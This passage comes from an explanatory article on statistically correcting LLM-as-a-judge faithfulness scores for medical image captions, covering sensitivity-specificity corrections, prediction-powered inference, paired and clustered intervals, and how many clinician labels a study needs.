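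Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and it accepts 80% of a model's claims. The corrected share is 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. The correction is small because the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel.

Suppose another model also gets 0.80, but the judge misses more of its errors because of its confident style, so specificity is only 0.50. Its corrected share is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, which is 10 percentage points below the first model's. A study that measured specificity on the first model's captions and applied it to both models would still report a tie.

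Correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make the comparison less accurate than the raw scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

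The formula failed because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the other figures. In the test of ragR, GPT-4o mini's kappa on the policy brief was about zero, so J was also about zero and no formula could have recovered the true share from those verdicts.

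Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the models and its interval. But a small difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share a correction. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 9 points between two models that were practically equal.

Specificity is usually the harder of the two rates to estimate, because most claims are supported. A random sample of 100 claims might include only 23 unsupported ones. If the judge rejects 16 of them, the estimated specificity is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.84. Across that interval, the corrected share in the first example ranges from 0.66 to 0.81.

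Planted errors are better used to compare types of error than to get more unsupported claims. If the judge rejects 87% of planted errors but only 70% of real ones, using the planted errors makes the corrected share 0.82 instead of 0.77.

Clinicians' labeling mistakes can also distort the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the clinicians mislabel 5% of all claims at random. They will label 140 claims as unsupported, 45 of which are actually supported. A perfect judge would then appear to have a specificity of 95/140, or 0.68. This is a good reason to have two clinicians label each claim independently and settle their disagreements.

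A study still needs the correction when the judge agrees closely with the clinicians. Arawjo simulated judges that were biased towards one of two equally good systems. In one case, the judge's yes-or-no verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.81, which researchers call "almost perfect". Statistical tests on the raw verdicts still found a false difference between the systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

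### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the clinicians' labels and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the sample:

corrected share = clinicians' share on the sample + λ × (judge's share on the other claims − judge's share on the sample)

Suppose the clinicians accept 78% of the sampled claims and the judge accepts 82% of the same claims, but the judge accepts only 80% of the others. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the corrected share is 0.78 + (0.80 − 0.82) = 0.76. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the clinicians' labels, λ is close to 0 and the verdicts barely affect the estimate. The formula also works with scores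 for whole captions, since it doesn't require yes-or-no verdicts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, with 40 to 50 labels per pair. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the older formula. A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide is nearly useless.

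The difference also matters with more labels. The table shows the results of the published variance formulas for the first example, with 2,000 claims, of which clinicians label a random 200. The calculation assumes that the claims are independent.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' 200 labels alone | 0.77 ± 0.058 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 0.77 ± 0.068 |
| PPI++ | 0.77 ± 0.044 |

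Here the older formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same with real judges. On chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than a score from the same number of human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled claims to be a random sample of the claims under test. If they are, it can correct for any bias in the judge, including bias towards one model's style, provided that clinicians label claims from each model. But if the labelled X-rays are mostly abnormal and the unlabelled ones are mostly normal, the corrected scores can be wrong.

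The older formula allows the share of supported claims to differ between the labelled set and the rest, so in principle a hospital could reuse old labels for a new batch of captions. But it makes the strong assumption that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the chatbot data, GPT-5.2's specificity was 0.64 for one pair of chatbots and 0.50 for another. A judge of captions may well be better at catching an invented tumour than a finding placed on the wrong side.

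PPI++ with a fresh random sample for each model is therefore the better default for captions, but its estimates can still be wrong when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test with Mistral Large, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval did not contain the true value.

### Intervals, pairs and claims from the same caption

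Even a perfect judge would leave uncertainty about which images happened to be in the test set. Suppose the faithfulness scores of individual captions have a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95% interval for the mean of 50 captions is then

± 1.96 × 0.25/√50 = ± 0.07

The MedGemma test set had 50 chest X-rays, so the fine-tuned model's mean faithfulness of 0.53 could plausibly have been between 0.46 and 0.60 on a similar set. This range is based on an assumed standard deviation because Lee and colleagues don't report the real one, which may be larger or smaller.

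The difference between two such means is even less certain, at ± 0.10, if the two models caption different images. But both versions of MedGemma captioned the same images, which allows a paired comparison. Researchers subtract one model's score from the other's on each image and calculate the interval from these differences. A blurred X-ray tends to lower both scores, so subtracting removes much of its effect. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the interval shrinks to ± 0.06. The gain of 0.14 on chest X-rays would then have an interval from 0.07 to 0.20, compared with 0.04 to 0.23 without pairing.

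Pairing matters most when two models are close. To distinguish a difference of 0.05 from zero, the study would need about 77 images with pairing and 192 per model without it. It would need roughly twice as many to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Counting claims instead of captions can make the results look more certain than they are. Fifty captions with six claims each contain 300 claims, which would give an interval of about ± 0.06 for a share near 0.5 if they were independent. They aren't, because one misreading can cause several errors. A model that mistakes a benign mole for melanoma may also invent an irregular border and uneven colour to match. With a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same caption, the effective number is

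300 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3) = 120

and the interval widens to about ± 0.09. The correction methods above have the same problem, since their standard formulas assume independent items.

The simplest remedy is to treat the image as the unit of analysis. Huang and colleagues did this for Jev. They bootstrapped, drawing new samples from the data thousands of times and recording how much the result varied. They drew whole studies to keep each patient's three generated reports together, and used the same draws for both metrics in a comparison. If a collection has several images of one patient, the patient should be the unit.

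Ordinary bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow for small test sets, and Arawjo advises against them below 100 items. In one demonstration with 20 items, 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. For continuous scores such as faithfulness, Arawjo recommends a t-interval calculated on a log-odds scale.

### How many expert labels are worth paying for?

The value of a judge depends mainly on how well its scores predict the clinicians'. If n is the number of labelled items, N is the total number and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then with PPI++ the labels are worth about

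n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. In the earlier example, r² is 0.47, so 200 labels are worth about 346.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan studies. When r² is 0.70, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Even an unlimited number of judge ratings would only reduce the human reviews needed to 60. When r² is 0.1, the judge adds very little. Matching the precision of 100 human reviews would take 95 human reviews with 200 judge ratings, or 92 with 400.

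These calculations require a guess at r² from a pilot study. If the guess is too high, the final interval will be wider than planned. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each model and an r² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

Kim also considers labeling more of the kinds of items that the judge handles badly. This saves up to 13% of the labels when the judge is very good on one kind and very poor on another, but barely 2% when the gap is moderate. For most captioning studies, a simple random sample is probably good enough.

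The judge costs very little compared with clinicians' time. Jev's verdicts cost less than $0.03 per 100 pairs of reports, not counting the work of splitting the reports into claims. If reading an image and checking its caption takes three minutes, one clinician would need about 17 hours to check both MedGemma versions' captions of all 168 test images. That seems manageable for a study that claims to have reduced hallucination, and checking every caption by hand would make the judge unnecessary. Arawjo similarly recommends a mixed design only when there is too much material to grade by hand.

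For a large benchmark, it is more practical to check a random sample of captions. Checking one team's captions for all 19,267 test images in the 2025 ImageCLEFmedical competition would take over 960 hours. A random 200 would take 10 hours, which is reasonable for getting an average score with a known margin of error.

Checking a random sample of captions isn't enough to rule out rare, dangerous mistakes. If 1% of captions miss an urgent finding, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of those captions. Clinicians should therefore also read the captions of all images with a known urgent finding, such as a pneumothorax, and the study should report those results separately from the random sample.
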